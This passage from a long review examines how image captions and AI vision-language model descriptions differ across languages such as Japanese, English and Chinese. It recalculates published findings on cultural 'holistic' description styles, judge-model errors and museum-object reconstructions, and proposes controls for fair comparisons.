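Here f(o, c) is 1 if caption c mentions o and 0 if it doesn't. A specific word also counts towards the broader categories it belongs to. For the photograph of Balinese dancers, one Dutch caption mentions dancers, another mentions "two people" and the third mentions only a costume. The saliency of "person" in Dutch is therefore 2/3, and that of "dancer" is 1/3.

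Berger and Ponti applied this to 31 of the Crossmodal languages, leaving out five for which machine translation was unreliable. They translated the captions into English and matched the nouns to WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They also recorded by hand which of 25 broad categories were visible in each photograph, so that "a woman standing with her back to the camera" would not count as mentioning a camera in the picture. In a check of 155 captions, the method identified 247 things, 240 of them correctly.

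Across the 31 languages, writers usually mentioned animals, food and people when these were visible, with average saliencies between 0.66 and 0.69. They rarely mentioned jewellery (0.07) or clocks and watches (0.09). The languages differed most in how often writers mentioned the sky, followed by plants and mountains. Captions in different languages agree fairly well about the main subjects but less well about landscape, which is often in the background.

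Languages from nearby places had slightly more similar patterns. Berger and Ponti used the differences in saliency scores to calculate a distance between each pair of languages, then compared it with other distances. The correlation was 0.34 with geographic distance and 0.26 with distance on the family tree of languages. Both were statistically significant, but geographic distance accounts for only about 12% of the variation between pairs, and family-tree distance about 7%. Similarity in speech sounds showed no correlation. That measure doesn't cover word order, which is a more plausible influence on descriptions.

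### English and Japanese captions

For a closer comparison of two languages, Berger and Ponti turned to the COCO photographs and their English and Japanese captions. These were the largest ratios in each direction:

| More salient in English | English ÷ Japanese | More salient in Japanese | Japanese ÷ English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing implements | 2.06 | Clothing | 2.09 |
| Kitchen utensils | 1.43 | Body parts | 1.51 |
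| Buildings | 1.42 | Mountains | 1.42 |
| Furniture | 1.39 | Musical instruments | 1.32 |
| Bodies of water | 1.27 | Bags | 1.18 |

All the differences except the one for musical instruments were statistically significant. They don't show that English captions favor objects and Japanese captions favor backgrounds. Buildings, water and mountains are all often part of the setting, but the English captions mention buildings and water more, and the Japanese captions mention mountains more. Clothing and body parts usually belong to the person in the picture, who is often its main subject.

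The ratios can also make small differences look large. In a hypothetical case where 4% of English captions and 8% of Japanese captions mentioned clothing, the ratio would be 2, but 92% of the Japanese captions would not mention it. Berger and Ponti note that the largest ratios tend to involve things that writers in most languages seldom mention.

The clothing result is the most thoroughly checked. In COCO, it could have come from the instructions, because the English writers were told not to describe unimportant details, which could include a shirt, and the Japanese writers had no such rule. But the difference also appears in Crossmodal, where everyone had the same instructions and clothing was 3.78 times as salient in Japanese as in English, so the instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Berger and Ponti looked at particular garments, however, only shirts were significantly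 more salient in Japanese in both collections. The claim that these Japanese captions mention shirts more often is therefore safer than a claim about clothing in general, and much safer than one about what Japanese speakers notice.

A photograph may be familiar to one group of writers and foreign to another. *See It from My Perspective* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 80% of COCO's images come from North America or Europe. In Crossmodal, familiarity made little difference to how many things writers named in most languages, but people writing in Japanese, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino named more in photographs from places where their language is spoken. COCO may therefore underestimate how much Japanese writers say about scenes they know.

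Descriptions also depend on what a photograph contains. Berger and Ponti found that descriptions mention more in photographs from Japanese-speaking areas than in those from English-speaking areas, which fits Miyamoto and Nisbett's counts of objects in street scenes. The writers' language can't explain this difference, because it appears in all 31 languages. But the finding rests on only 100 photographs from each area, and the Crossmodal pictures can be repetitive. For example, 17 of the 100 from Ukrainian-speaking areas show a single protest.

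### How many people wrote the captions?

Berger and Ponti warn that Crossmodal had only two annotators per language, so a result for one language could reflect two people's preferences. They therefore used COCO for English and Japanese.

Thapliyal and colleagues, who created the dataset, describe it differently. They had two people caption each photograph, and refer to a pool of annotators for each language. Some photographs have three or more captions in the same language, including 829 in Dutch and 1,360 in German. The photograph of the dancers has three in Dutch. More than two people therefore probably wrote in Dutch, but they don't give the size of any pool.

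The warning may overstate the problem, but few writers would be a serious weakness even with thousands of captions. Suppose that people writing in the same language differ in how often they mention clothing, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between writers. If each language has m writers, and each of them writes a very large number of captions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two languages is:

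1.96 × 10 × √(2 ÷ m)

The uncertainty is about 20 points with two writers per language and less than 1 point with 1,000. More captions from the same two people would not reduce the 20 points. Ye and colleagues' results for human captions in seven languages come from the same collection, so they share this uncertainty.

### How training changes what a model sees

With a model, researchers can also change the training and see what happens. Ananthram and colleagues wanted to know whether vision-language models handle Western material better than East Asian material, and whether language is part of the reason. They measured "Western bias" as a ratio:

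bias = performance on Western material ÷ performance on East Asian material

The models named household objects, answered questions about photographs and chose the emotion that a painting evokes. A ratio of 1 means that a model performed equally well on Western and non-Western material. Nearly all the existing models tested did better on the Western material. Asking in Chinese instead of English reduced this bias in only 15 of 30 comparisons.

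To find out why, Ananthram and colleagues built their own models by joining the same image encoder to one of two language models. Llama 2 had learned mostly from English text, while Baichuan 2 had learned from a balanced mixture of English and Chinese. The two were the same size and had learned from the same amount of text. The clearest results came from paintings that English-speaking and Chinese-speaking annotators disagreed about, with one group choosing a positive emotion and the other a negative one:

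| Western bias on disputed paintings | Prompt in English | Prompt in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 2 | 3.45 | 2.47 |
| Built on Baichuan 2 | 2.71 | 1.23 |

Prompting in Chinese helped both models, but it helped more when the language model had been trained on a lot of Chinese text. A model that writes fluent Chinese may therefore still respond to a painting much as English speakers do. Later training also matters. When the researchers trained Baichuan 2 to interpret images in both languages instead of only one, its bias with English prompts rose from 2.71 to 5.50.

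For questions in Chinese about photographs, replacing Llama 2 with Baichuan 2 reduced the bias from 1.50 to 1.17. The reduction is more informative than either ratio alone because the Western and Chinese questions came from different benchmarks, so a ratio above 1 could partly mean that the Chinese questions were harder. But a ratio can fall because a model gets worse at the Western material. Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 also come from different developers, so the language mixture may not be the only relevant difference between them.

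None of these tasks involved free description, so the study doesn't show what the models would mention in a caption. The models are also several generations old. Ananthram and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country or language as a fixed culture risks reinforcing stereotypes.

Translated training captions can cause related problems. Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025), in *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*, trained a model to match photographs with captions, then tested it on captions by native speakers. The score is the percentage of searches in which the right match appeared among the top results, averaged over several cut-offs:

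| Training captions | Tested on Japanese | Tested on German |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translations from English | 38.5 | 37.4 |
| The same, plus rewritten captions | 41.2 | 38.8 |
| Captions by native speakers | 44.7 | 38.8 |

A vision-language model rewrote each caption using the photograph and an example of how an English speaker and a native speaker of the target language had each described a similar photograph. This closed the whole gap for German but less than half of it for Japanese. The remaining gap is not necessarily cultural, because machine translation may be worse into Japanese than into German. In an example from Yoshikawa and colleagues, a model described a tray of doughnuts in English as "a bunch of food", and the Japanese translation turned "bunch" into a word for a bundle.

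Rewriting captions in the Japanese manner raised the Chinese score from 51.9 to 54.4, but general rewriting with no Japanese examples raised it to 54.8. The improvement therefore doesn't show that Japanese and Chinese speakers share an East Asian way of describing pictures.

Buettner and colleagues also counted words in the COCO captions. The English captions used "furniture" 4.2 times as often as the translated Japanese ones. The Japanese captions mentioned bread 2.8 times as often as the English ones, partly because some called a sandwich "bread with meat". They also mentioned sunglasses 5.6 times as often. The researchers suggest this may be because sunglasses are less common in Japan, but they did not test that explanation. Another possible explanation is that the English captions were written under the rule against unimportant details.

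### Controls for a fair comparison

These studies suggest what a comparison between languages needs:

- The same photographs in every language. They should include similar numbers from each place in the comparison, and the results for each place should appear separately, so that readers can see the effect of familiarity.
- The same instructions, including any rules about length, detail and background. If each group reads them in its own language, a bilingual person should check that the versions ask for the same thing. Researchers should also report how long the captions are, because longer ones have room for more objects.
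- Many writers in each language. A hundred people who describe 20 photographs each are better than two people who describe 1,000 each. The data should record who wrote which caption, so that the analysis can allow for personal habits.
- Equal numbers of captions in the sets. Researchers can then check whether adding a caption in another language contributes more than adding one by a new writer in the same language.
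- A translation check on the captions that the study actually uses. Ye and colleagues' bilingual raters gave the translations 4.68 out of 5 on average, but they saw only captions by models, not those by people. Their English captions also needed no translation, so any errors affected only the other languages. Translating the English captions into Japanese and back before counting would show how much translation alone changes the numbers.
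- For captions by a model, the same model and settings in each language, with several captions for each photograph. Speakers of each language should first confirm that the model writes it competently. If the question is about people, the study also needs captions by people.

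## Testing a claim of cultural style: a Japanese and English study recalculated

Sabir and colleagues meet one of these conditions, because they had GPT-4o describe the same photographs in English and in Japanese. In their study, published in July 2025, they examined whether descriptions in Japanese are more "holistic" than descriptions in English, and found that they broadly are. They also report enough numbers to estimate how much of that result comes from grammar, from the choice of photographs and from the judge model.

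### What the judge scored

The main test used 5,000 COCO photographs. The researchers started with 7,000 and ran four object-detection programs on each. They kept a photograph if at least three of the six pairs of programs closely agreed about what was in it. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3 then described the photographs in English and Japanese, and VILA-JP, a model built for Japanese, described them in Japanese.

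The judge, GPT-4o, received labelled examples before labelling the descriptions. One version used five chosen at random, and the other used six, three of each kind.

The paper defines a holistic description as one that emphasises the broader scene, but its labels depend on how a description begins, as the notes to the results tables confirm. A description that opens with a dog and then describes the room for four sentences would count as analytic.

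Even on the narrow question, the labels in the paper's printed samples are inconsistent. In one sample, VILA-JP describes "a herd of zebras grazing in a field of dry soil". The field comes first in the Japanese, and the label is "background first". In another, it describes "the roof of a building near the sea". The sea also comes first in the Japanese, but the label is "object first". A third description opens with several elephants, but its label is "background first".

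### Language, photographs and models

These are GPT-4o's scores when the judge saw the six balanced examples:

| Share of descriptions labelled holistic | COCO photographs | Photographs from Japan |
|---|---|---|
| In English | 19.80% | 57.60% |
| In Spanish | 19.12% | 67.60% |
| In Japanese | 28.64% | 73.37% |

Changing the language from English to Japanese raised the score on the COCO photographs by 8.84 points. With 5,000 photographs, the margin of error on that difference is less than 2 points, so chance does not plausibly explain it. But changing the photographs raised the English score by 37.80 points, more than four times as much.

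Sabir and colleagues attribute this second increase to the cultural origin of the photographs, but the way they chose the photographs is a simpler explanation. They filtered the COCO set for clear objects. For the Japanese set, they took 6,435 photographs by a contributor called The Pioneer, removed duplicates and pictures of screens, signs and posters, and then picked 1,000 by hand so that scenes dominated by the background were as common as scenes dominated by an object. A model that began with whatever dominated the picture would score about 50% on such a set, wherever the photographs came from. The COCO filter also affected the results, as GPT-4o's English score was 26.20% on 1,000 COCO photographs chosen without this filter.

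The Spanish scores are also awkward for a division into East and West. The researchers added Spanish as a second Western language, and on the COCO photographs it behaves like English. On the photographs from Japan it scores 10 points above English and about 6 below Japanese. (The paper does not specify which examples the judge saw for the 67.60%. With the five random ones, GPT-4o's Japanese score on these photographs was 63.86%, so Spanish would be the most "holistic" of the three languages.)

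If models absorb a cultural way of seeing from Japanese training data, VILA-JP should score highest. It scored 16.90% on the COCO photographs, less than GPT-4o did in English. Sabir and colleagues suggest that such models have an English bias even when they write Japanese, and that larger models reproduce cultural styles better. Either could be true, but if a high score is evidence of Japanese culture and a low score is evidence of English bias, no score could count against the theory. Size made almost no difference for Gemma 3 in English, where the 12-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions scored 13.78% and 13.54%.

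### How the judge's examples changed the result

For each model, the next table shows how many points higher its Japanese descriptions scored than its English ones. HERON and JA-VLM are small sets of images from Japan. The columns differ only in the judge's examples.

| Model and images | Five random examples | Six balanced examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, COCO | −1.00 | 7.60 |
| GPT-4o, COCO | 4.42 | 8.84 |
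| GPT-4o, 1,000 photographs from Japan | 4.76 | 15.77 |
| GPT-4o, HERON | 9.30 | 25.58 |
| GPT-4o, JA-VLM | 14.29 | 42.85 |

The balanced examples at least doubled every difference for GPT-4o. For Gemma, they reversed the direction of the difference. On JA-VLM, the score for GPT-4o's Japanese descriptions rose from 38.10% to 61.90%, while the score for its English descriptions fell from 23.81% to 19.05%.

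Balanced examples are a sensible choice, since five random ones might nearly all be of one kind. That doesn't make the resulting labels correct, and only people who read the language can check them. Three native Japanese speakers labelled 200 descriptions of random COCO photographs by each of two models, and OpenAI's o3 acted as a second judge model:

| Share labelled holistic | Native speakers | GPT-4o as judge | o3 as judge |
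|---|---|---|---|
| VILA-JP | 15.33% | 19.50% | 19.00% |
| GPT-4o in Japanese | 17.75% | 29.00% | 26.50% |

Sabir and colleagues take this as confirmation that GPT-4o writes holistic descriptions in Japanese. People ranked the two models in the same order as the judges, but the difference they found was only 2.42 points, compared with 9.50 for the judge. That is within the margin of error, which is about 7 points with 200 descriptions from each model.

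The judge also labelled more of GPT-4o's Japanese descriptions holistic than native speakers did. The excess of 11.25 points is larger than the 8.84-point difference between Japanese and English on the COCO photographs. If the judge overcounted equally in English, the errors would cancel out and leave the difference unchanged. But the native speakers labelled only Japanese descriptions, so the size of the error in English is unknown. The error also varied between models in Japanese, as the excess for VILA-JP was only 4.17 points.

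Unequal errors can create a difference from nothing. Let *h* be the true share of descriptions that begin with the background, *s* the share of those that the judge labels correctly, and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly labels holistic. Then:

judge's score = h × s + (1 − h) × f

Suppose that *h* is 15% in both languages and that the judge never misses a real case, so *s* is 1. If *f* is 14% in Japanese and 5% in English, the scores are:

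Japanese: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.14 ≈ 0.27

English: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.19

The judge's labels would show a gap of nearly 8 points between two identical sets of descriptions. The 14% is realistic because, if the judge correctly labelled every real case in GPT-4o's Japanese descriptions, it must have mislabelled 11.25 ÷ 82.25, or about 14%, of the rest. The 5% for English is invented, because nobody has measured it.

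### Percentages that do not fit the samples

The largest differences in the paper come from the two small sets. The paper lists 21 images for HERON, but a share of 21 images can only change in steps of 4.76 points, so the 25.58% in the HERON column is impossible. All 12 holistic percentages in that column match whole-number counts out of 43, including 25.58%, which is 11 out of 43. The paper lists 42 images for JA-VLM, but all 12 of its percentages match whole-number counts out of 21. They would also fit 42 images if every count were even, which has a chance of about 1 in 4,000. The two columns may have been swapped, although the percentages in the HERON column imply 43 images, one more than the 42 listed for JA-VLM.

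The human ratings have a similar problem. Three people who each label 200 descriptions give 600 ratings, and 15.33% of 600 is 92. But 17.75% of 600 is 106.5, which is not a whole number. That percentage would fit 71 out of 400, as if only two people had rated those descriptions.

These are probably slips in reporting, and they do not affect the COCO results. They do affect how seriously to take a figure like 61.90%. If it means 13 images out of 21, its 95% margin of error is:

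1.96 × √(0.619 × 0.381 ÷ 21) ≈ 0.21, or 21 points

The rise from 38.10% to 61.90% after the change in examples would then be five images. With the balanced examples, the Japanese and English counts are 13 and 4 images, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With the random examples, they are 8 and 5, a gap of 14 percentage points with a margin of error of about 28. An evaluator who ran only one version would have reported a large difference or none, depending on which examples they used.

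### The translation test

The most informative experiment in the paper uses captions written by people instead of the models' descriptions. Sabir and colleagues took 5,000 English captions and a set of Japanese captions of COCO photographs. They translated each set into the other language with GPT-4o and Google Translate, and had the judge score the originals and the translations.

| Who wrote the captions | Scored in English | Scored in Japanese |
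|---|---|---|
| English captioners | 12.34% (original) | 27.54% (translation) |
| Japanese captioners | 16.26% (translation) | 27.48% (original) |

An ordinary comparison would use only the two originals, 12.34% and 27.48%, and show the Japanese captions to be 15.14 points more holistic. The translations make it possible to divide that gap into two parts.

Each row keeps the writers the same and changes the language. The English captions gained 15.20 points in Japanese, and the Japanese captions lost 11.22 points in English. The average is 13.21 points, a figure that the paper also reports. Each column keeps the language the same and changes the writers. In English, the Japanese captioners' texts scored 3.92 points higher, and in Japanese they scored 0.06 points lower, an average of 1.93. The two averages add up to the original gap:

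13.21 + 1.93 = 15.14

Language therefore accounts for 87% of the gap. The other 13% covers everything that differed between the two groups of writers, including their instructions, personal habits and culture.

Even 13% may be too much, because translation itself can affect the score. The researchers also translated the English captions into Japanese and back. These versions scored 15.20%, compared with 12.34% for the originals, although the writers and the final language were the same. The Japanese captioners' 16.26% is therefore best compared with this 15.20%, since both sets of texts were machine-translated from Japanese into English. The difference of 1.06 points is within the margin of error, which is about 1.4 points with 5,000 captions in each set, so in this comparison the judge's scores show no clear difference between the two groups of writers.

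The Japanese captions come from a dataset that Takashi Miyazaki and Nobuyuki Shimizu published in 2016, for which crowd workers wrote new captions in Japanese for the photographs. Sabir and colleagues instead describe them as professional translations of the English captions. If they were, 27.48% and 27.54% would be scores for two translations of the same text, and their similarity would be unsurprising. In fact, the judge rated English captions translated into Japanese almost exactly as "holistic" as captions that Japanese people had written themselves. This is stronger evidence against a cultural interpretation than the paper suggests.

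### How word order can produce the gap

Translation can change how a caption opens because Japanese puts modifiers before the noun. "A dog asleep on a red sofa" can become *akai sofa de nete iru inu*, or word for word "red sofa on sleeping dog". The content is the same, but a judge that looks at the beginning will find a dog in the English caption and a sofa in the Japanese one.

Some captions keep their order in Japanese. "A dog is sleeping on a sofa" can become *inu ga sofa de nete iru*, with the dog still first. This fits the finding that translation into Japanese changed the label of only about one in six of the English captions that had counted as analytic, after allowing for any that changed the other way.

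Tajima and Duffield raised the same objection to the underwater experiment in *Japanese Versus Chinese Differences in Picture Description and Recall* (2010), an early version of their comparison of Japanese, Chinese and British participants. A Japanese sentence normally ends with the main verb, so anything a speaker says about the context has to come before it. English speakers have more chances to mention the main object early, whatever they noticed first.

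In one task, 43 speakers of Japanese, 33 of English and 44 of Chinese wrote about scenes from three children's books. Japanese speakers put some of the context before the main event in an average of 2.86 of their three accounts, compared with 2.33 for Chinese speakers and 1.55 for English speakers. Chinese grammar is also between the other two, since verbs usually come before their objects, as in English, but descriptions come before the noun, as in Japanese. The instructions asked everyone to explain when, where and why the events were happening, so the task invited more context than a request for a caption would.

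Word order does not explain everything that Tajima and Duffield found, because grammar determines where an object appears in a sentence but not whether a speaker mentions it. When the same people described photographs, the Japanese speakers mentioned 15.05 peripheral things on average, the English speakers 7.48 and the Chinese speakers 3.43. The researchers conjecture that speaking Japanese trains people to attend to backgrounds, and the abstract of the published version, *Linguistic versus cultural relativity* (2012), presents the results as support for a linguistic explanation over a cultural one. That claim goes further than the evidence because the design, like that of the later study with Korean speakers, cannot isolate the effect of grammar.

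Grammar alone does not explain the order of some of GPT-4o's Japanese descriptions. For the photograph of the motorbike on a beach, it described the sand and palm trees in one sentence and the motorbike in the next, though Japanese grammar would have allowed the reverse. Japanese writers, and models trained on their texts, may therefore give more space to settings. The translation test cannot rule that out, because the judge's score does not separate the order that grammar favours from the order that a writer chooses, and does not measure the amount of background.

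Sabir and colleagues deserve credit for running the test and reporting what it showed. They mention word order alongside the results and accept in their discussion that a language's syntax helps shape descriptions. In an appendix, they list three influences on the scores and identify the output language as the most consistent. But they give culture a larger role in the abstract, where they conclude that models "reproduce cultural behaviors embedded in the training data".

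### Tests that word order cannot affect

Word order cannot affect a rating on a seven-point scale, so studies of ratings avoid this problem. In the best known, *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave models psychological tests in Chinese and English. Dolan (2026) reports in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* that they ran each test 100 times per language on both GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

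In one task, the models rated how much a person's behaviour came from their character or from the situation. In another, they judged valid but absurd arguments, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants. In a third, they estimated how likely it was that two kindergarteners who fight would become lovers as adults. In Chinese, both models gave more weight to situations, rejected more of the absurd arguments and expected more change, all of which count as holistic under the theory.

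The language also affected advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes a test in which GPT, given two insurance slogans, tended to choose "Your future, your peace of mind" in English and one about the family's future in Chinese. Lu and his co-authors think the answers reflect patterns in the training text. They do not say that the models have a culture, and they warn against generalising to other models.

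Running a test 100 times shows how a model answers the questions in it, but not how it would answer similar ones. In *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) report that the original tasks had only 4 to 12 questions each. They wrote sets of 30 to 60 questions and tried them on eight newer models. Prompt language made a significant difference for three of the eight models on attribution and for none on the absurd arguments. They conclude that prompt language has a minimal effect.

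Sun and Wang could not repeat the study exactly because Lu and colleagues had not released their questions. They report that their attribution task also told models in both languages to respond as an "average Chinese person". Lu and colleagues had found that such an instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it could have removed the difference Sun and Wang were looking for. Their failure to find that difference is therefore weak evidence against the original result. The lack of any effect on the absurd arguments is harder to dismiss, although the models and settings had changed there too.

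In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 describe pictures of complex scenes in English and Chinese, with 100 runs for each combination. The descriptions named an average of 10.90 objects in English and 10.06 in Chinese, although the theory predicts more contextual detail in Chinese. The difference between models was over four times as large, with 12.31 objects for ERNIE and 8.66 for GPT-4o. The count includes main objects as well as background ones, so it is only a rough measure of attention to context.

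The models also took a word-grouping test like the one that Ji and colleagues gave to students. ERNIE favoured grouping words by relationship less in Chinese (5.30) than in English (6.78), the opposite of the pattern among students from mainland China. Hu and colleagues call such patterns "machine culture". The name fits poorly because the direction of the results changes from one task to the next, but the results are good evidence against treating a Chinese prompt as a stand-in for a Chinese person.

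### How the format of a question changes the answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) measured how much trivial changes to a survey affect models' apparent cultural values. They gave five models 180 questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, average human answers typically differed by 0.114 between countries. Changing the format often moved the models' answers by more than that.

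They also found that asking a model to give reasons before a rating could change the rating. In a test with job applicants' cover letters, this significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. Sun and Wang required reasons for every answer, which may also explain why their results differ from those of Lu and colleagues.

Khan and colleagues' most striking example tests a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The earlier study behind the claim had made the model choose between two options. GPT-4o again ranked the countries when Khan and colleagues used a four-point scale with no neutral answer. But when they added a neutral answer, the model chose it in every comparison, so all 11 countries ranked equally.

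Sabir and colleagues gave their judge the same kind of forced choice. It had to call each description holistic or analytic, even one like "a motorcycle parked near a beach", which puts both parts of the scene in a single phrase. Adding a third label would show how many of the 28.64% were mixed or unclear. Khan and colleagues conclude that a narrow cultural evaluation can be made to support almost any claim, but not that cultural evaluations are worthless. They recommend that researchers record their plans in advance and have others try to overturn the result.

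### Tests for a claim of cultural style

A claim that descriptions in one language show a different cultural style from those in another should survive these tests:

- **Translation.** Translate each set of captions into the other language and back, and score every version. If the scores follow the language and not the writers, the finding is about the language.
- **A measure that ignores order.** Count how much of each description concerns the background, wherever it appears.
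- **A language that separates grammar from region.** *Does Language Matter?* notes that nearly all the earlier studies of culture and visual attention that it reviewed compared one East Asian group with one Western group, which cannot separate the two. Turkish puts details before nouns and verbs at the end, as Japanese does. If Turkish captions score like Japanese ones, word order is a better explanation than East Asian culture. Chinese is less useful for captions because it too puts descriptions before nouns.
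- **Photographs chosen by one rule.** Apply the same filter to photographs from each country. A difference between hand-picked landscapes and filtered objects says nothing about either country.
- **Human labels in every language.** Native speakers should label a random sample without seeing the judge's answers. Report the judge's errors for each language and each model. If they differ by as much as the supposed cultural difference, there is no finding yet.
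- **Other examples, labels and wordings.** Change the judge's examples, add a category for mixed cases and rephrase the prompt, then publish the whole range of results. A difference that changes direction, as Gemma's did, is not a property of the descriptions.
- **Enough different items.** Use many photographs or questions instead of many runs of a few, and print the counts beside the percentages. "13 of 21" warns a reader in a way that "61.90%" does not.
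- **A second task.** If the claim is about a general style, the same models should show it in another task that the theory covers, such as grouping words.
- **A result that would count against the claim.** Write it down before collecting the data, then ask a colleague who doubts the claim to look for an analysis that reverses it. In the Japanese and English study, that result could have been a low score for the model trained on Japanese.

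## Checking whether a description turns a particular thing into a cultural type

The tests above apply to claims about speakers of a language, but a description can also misrepresent the object in the picture. Jiang and colleagues discuss a set of four nineteenth-century Chinese wall panels. According to the account they give, someone chose slabs of stone whose natural patterns resembled landscapes, then cut and mounted them. A model described the panels as paintings "executed in ink on stone" and placed them in the tradition of China's scholar-painters. It got the country and century right, and its text reads like a museum label, but if the account is correct, it was wrong to call the panels paintings.

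### Why the right culture is not enough

On that account, the model got the type information about the panels right but the instance information wrong, because how an object was made is part of what distinguishes it. Type information can also include stereotypes a model has learned.

A good description usually covers both the type of object and the particular instance. A reader unfamiliar with Japanese votive paintings needs to know what such paintings are for, and then what is on this one. For a votive painting from 1649, a model wrote mostly about the lion, "a protective creature in East Asian tradition", and the good fortune that peonies suggest. It mentioned the writing around the edges but did not explain it, although the people who examined the painting for the study gave the writing as much importance as the lion. Most of the description could be true, but most of it would also fit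 other votive paintings.

A writer who knows only what kind of object they are describing can still name its culture correctly and fill in the rest of the description from general knowledge. Readers rarely notice, because typical details are plausible. A quick check is to ask whether each sentence would also be true of another object of the same kind.

### Turning descriptions back into pictures

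*Polytropos*, which Jiang and colleagues published in November 2026, makes this loss visible by having an image generator draw each object from its description. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fifteen models described 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the J. Paul Getty Museum. The researchers kept the five models that wrote coherent, complete texts for more than 90% of the objects, and selected 374 objects from four regions. For 230 of these, they also had a description by the museum.
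2. An OpenAI image generator drew a picture from each of the 2,100 descriptions without seeing the photograph. It refused 49 of them, which counted as failures.
3. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as the *recogniser*, looked at each picture without the text and named a culture.
4. A judge model decided whether that answer agreed with the museum's record.
5. The recogniser also named a culture for each original photograph, as a baseline.

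If descriptions preserve an object's cultural type but lose the details that distinguish it, images reconstructed from them should be easy to assign to a culture but hard to recognise as particular objects. The results fit this prediction. The recogniser named the recorded culture for 52.14% of the photographs and for 54.55% to 59.09% of the reconstructions, depending on which model wrote the descriptions. It reported recognising the specific object in 2.67% of the photographs but only 0.49% of the reconstructions.

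The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because the recogniser identified hardly any of the objects even in the photographs. It identified 10 out of 374 (2.67%), and only three of those identifications matched the catalogue. For the reconstructions, one out of 1,821 matched.

The gains in culture are also uncertain. With GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions, the recogniser corrected 51 errors it had made from the photographs but made 25 new ones, a net gain of 26 objects, or 6.95 percentage points. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's descriptions, the net gain was 5.61 points. For the other three models, the 95% interval for the gain includes zero.

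The wording of the question matters about as much. GPT-4.1-mini named the culture correctly for 52.14% of the same 374 photographs when asked for the culture alone, which is the baseline, and for 57.75% when also asked for the title, period, origin and creator. The reconstructions might also have scored higher with the longer question, so this doesn't cancel the gains, but a difference of five or six points is weak evidence.

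### What else could produce the types

The describing models received catalogue data along with the photographs, and this data included a culture for 328 of the original 750 objects. A model could copy "Chinese" from the record into its description, and the generator would then draw something recognisably Chinese. The recogniser was given the photographs without the catalogue data, so the copied labels alone could explain why the reconstructions scored higher.

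The instructions are another possible cause. They told the models to put cultural and historical significance ahead of "exhaustive visual listing", and to rely on visual form only when there was little else to say. They also required at least one detail specific to the object and warned against stereotypes, but they asked for much of the type information that the researchers found. The Cleveland Museum of Art's style guide, which limits descriptions to what the image shows, might produce quite different results.

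The generator adds details that are not in the text. In an earlier trial, it put lids on vases that had none in the photograph. It also made a portrait on a jar face the wrong way, because the text did not give the direction. Of these examples, the describer made a mistake only with a wall light, where the text described a classical mask and symmetrical arms on an object with animal heads and asymmetrical branches. An evaluator has to read the text beside both pictures to tell whether the describer or the generator made a mistake.

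Some detail would be lost with any subject. In *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2025) had a model describe 150 generated images, including a cartoon creature with rabbit ears, and then generated new images from the descriptions. They measured substantial visual differences in 99.3% of the pairs. A reconstruction that looks unlike the original is therefore a sign of cultural stereotyping only if typical details have replaced the missing ones.

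### Models compared with curators

Jiang and colleagues compared the models' descriptions of 230 objects with the museums' own. With images reconstructed from the museums' texts, the recogniser gained 25 objects and lost 27. With the models' texts, it gained 25 to 35 and lost 21 to 27. They conclude that models lose recorded cultures about as often as curators do, but more often move an object towards what is typical of its culture.

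The numbers support this only weakly. One of the five models gained as many objects as the curators did, and the interval for every model's net change on these 230 objects includes zero. Of the objects, 199 come from Europe or the ancient Mediterranean and only 13 from East Asia, so the comparison shows little about how models and curators differ on Chinese or Japanese work.

The wording of the texts differs more clearly. A newer OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, read each description and answered whether it recognised a particular museum object. It answered yes for 32.61% of the museum texts, compared with 7.83% to 13.04% of the AI-written texts, depending on the model that wrote them. Curators' wording therefore seems to point to a particular object more often.

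But most of these claims were not confirmed. Of the 75 from museum texts, 22 matched the catalogue, 13 failed the check and 40 did not include enough information to check. If we count only confirmed matches, the rates were 9.57% for the museum texts and 4.35% to 7.39% for the models, a much smaller gap. Museums also publish these texts online, so gpt-6.1-sol may have learned from some of them.

### Why East Asian objects score so high

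The differences between regions are far larger than those between models:

| Region | Culture recognised in photographs | Culture recognised in reconstructions, five models together |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Ancient Mediterranean | 56.0% | 61.2% |
| Europe | 54.5% | 52.7% |
| Americas | 25.0% | 32.8% |

The gap between East Asia and the Americas was 55.0 points for the photographs and 53.6 for the reconstructions, a change well within the margin of error. The descriptions did not cause the gap and did little to reduce it.

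Museum records list 99 of the 100 objects from the Americas as "American", but many American makers worked in European styles. Jiang, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *Pothen*, tested nine models on the same museum collection and found that they tended to judge an object's culture by the style it resembled. One model correctly named the Union Porcelain Works, an American firm, as the maker of a dish, but gave its culture as European. Across the nine models, 83.52% of correct answers about the maker came with a mistake in at least one other field.

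Some of the low scores for American objects do not reflect a lack of knowledge. In *Polytropos*, the recogniser's instructions allowed it to answer with an object's "stylistic culture". "European Rococo" can therefore be a reasonable answer for an American piece in that style, even though it does not match the museum's label.

The high scores for East Asia also need careful interpretation. A picture scores well when it has the features that the recogniser associates with Chinese or Japanese art, so a description could raise the score by replacing every unusual feature of a Japanese print with a typical one. Using culture recognition to measure quality would therefore reward descriptions that turn a particular work into a cultural type.

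### Counting listed stereotypes

It takes less work to compare a model's words with a list of known stereotypes. Two studies from 2026 show how much this method can do. Both tested image generators, but researchers can apply the same kind of count to captions.

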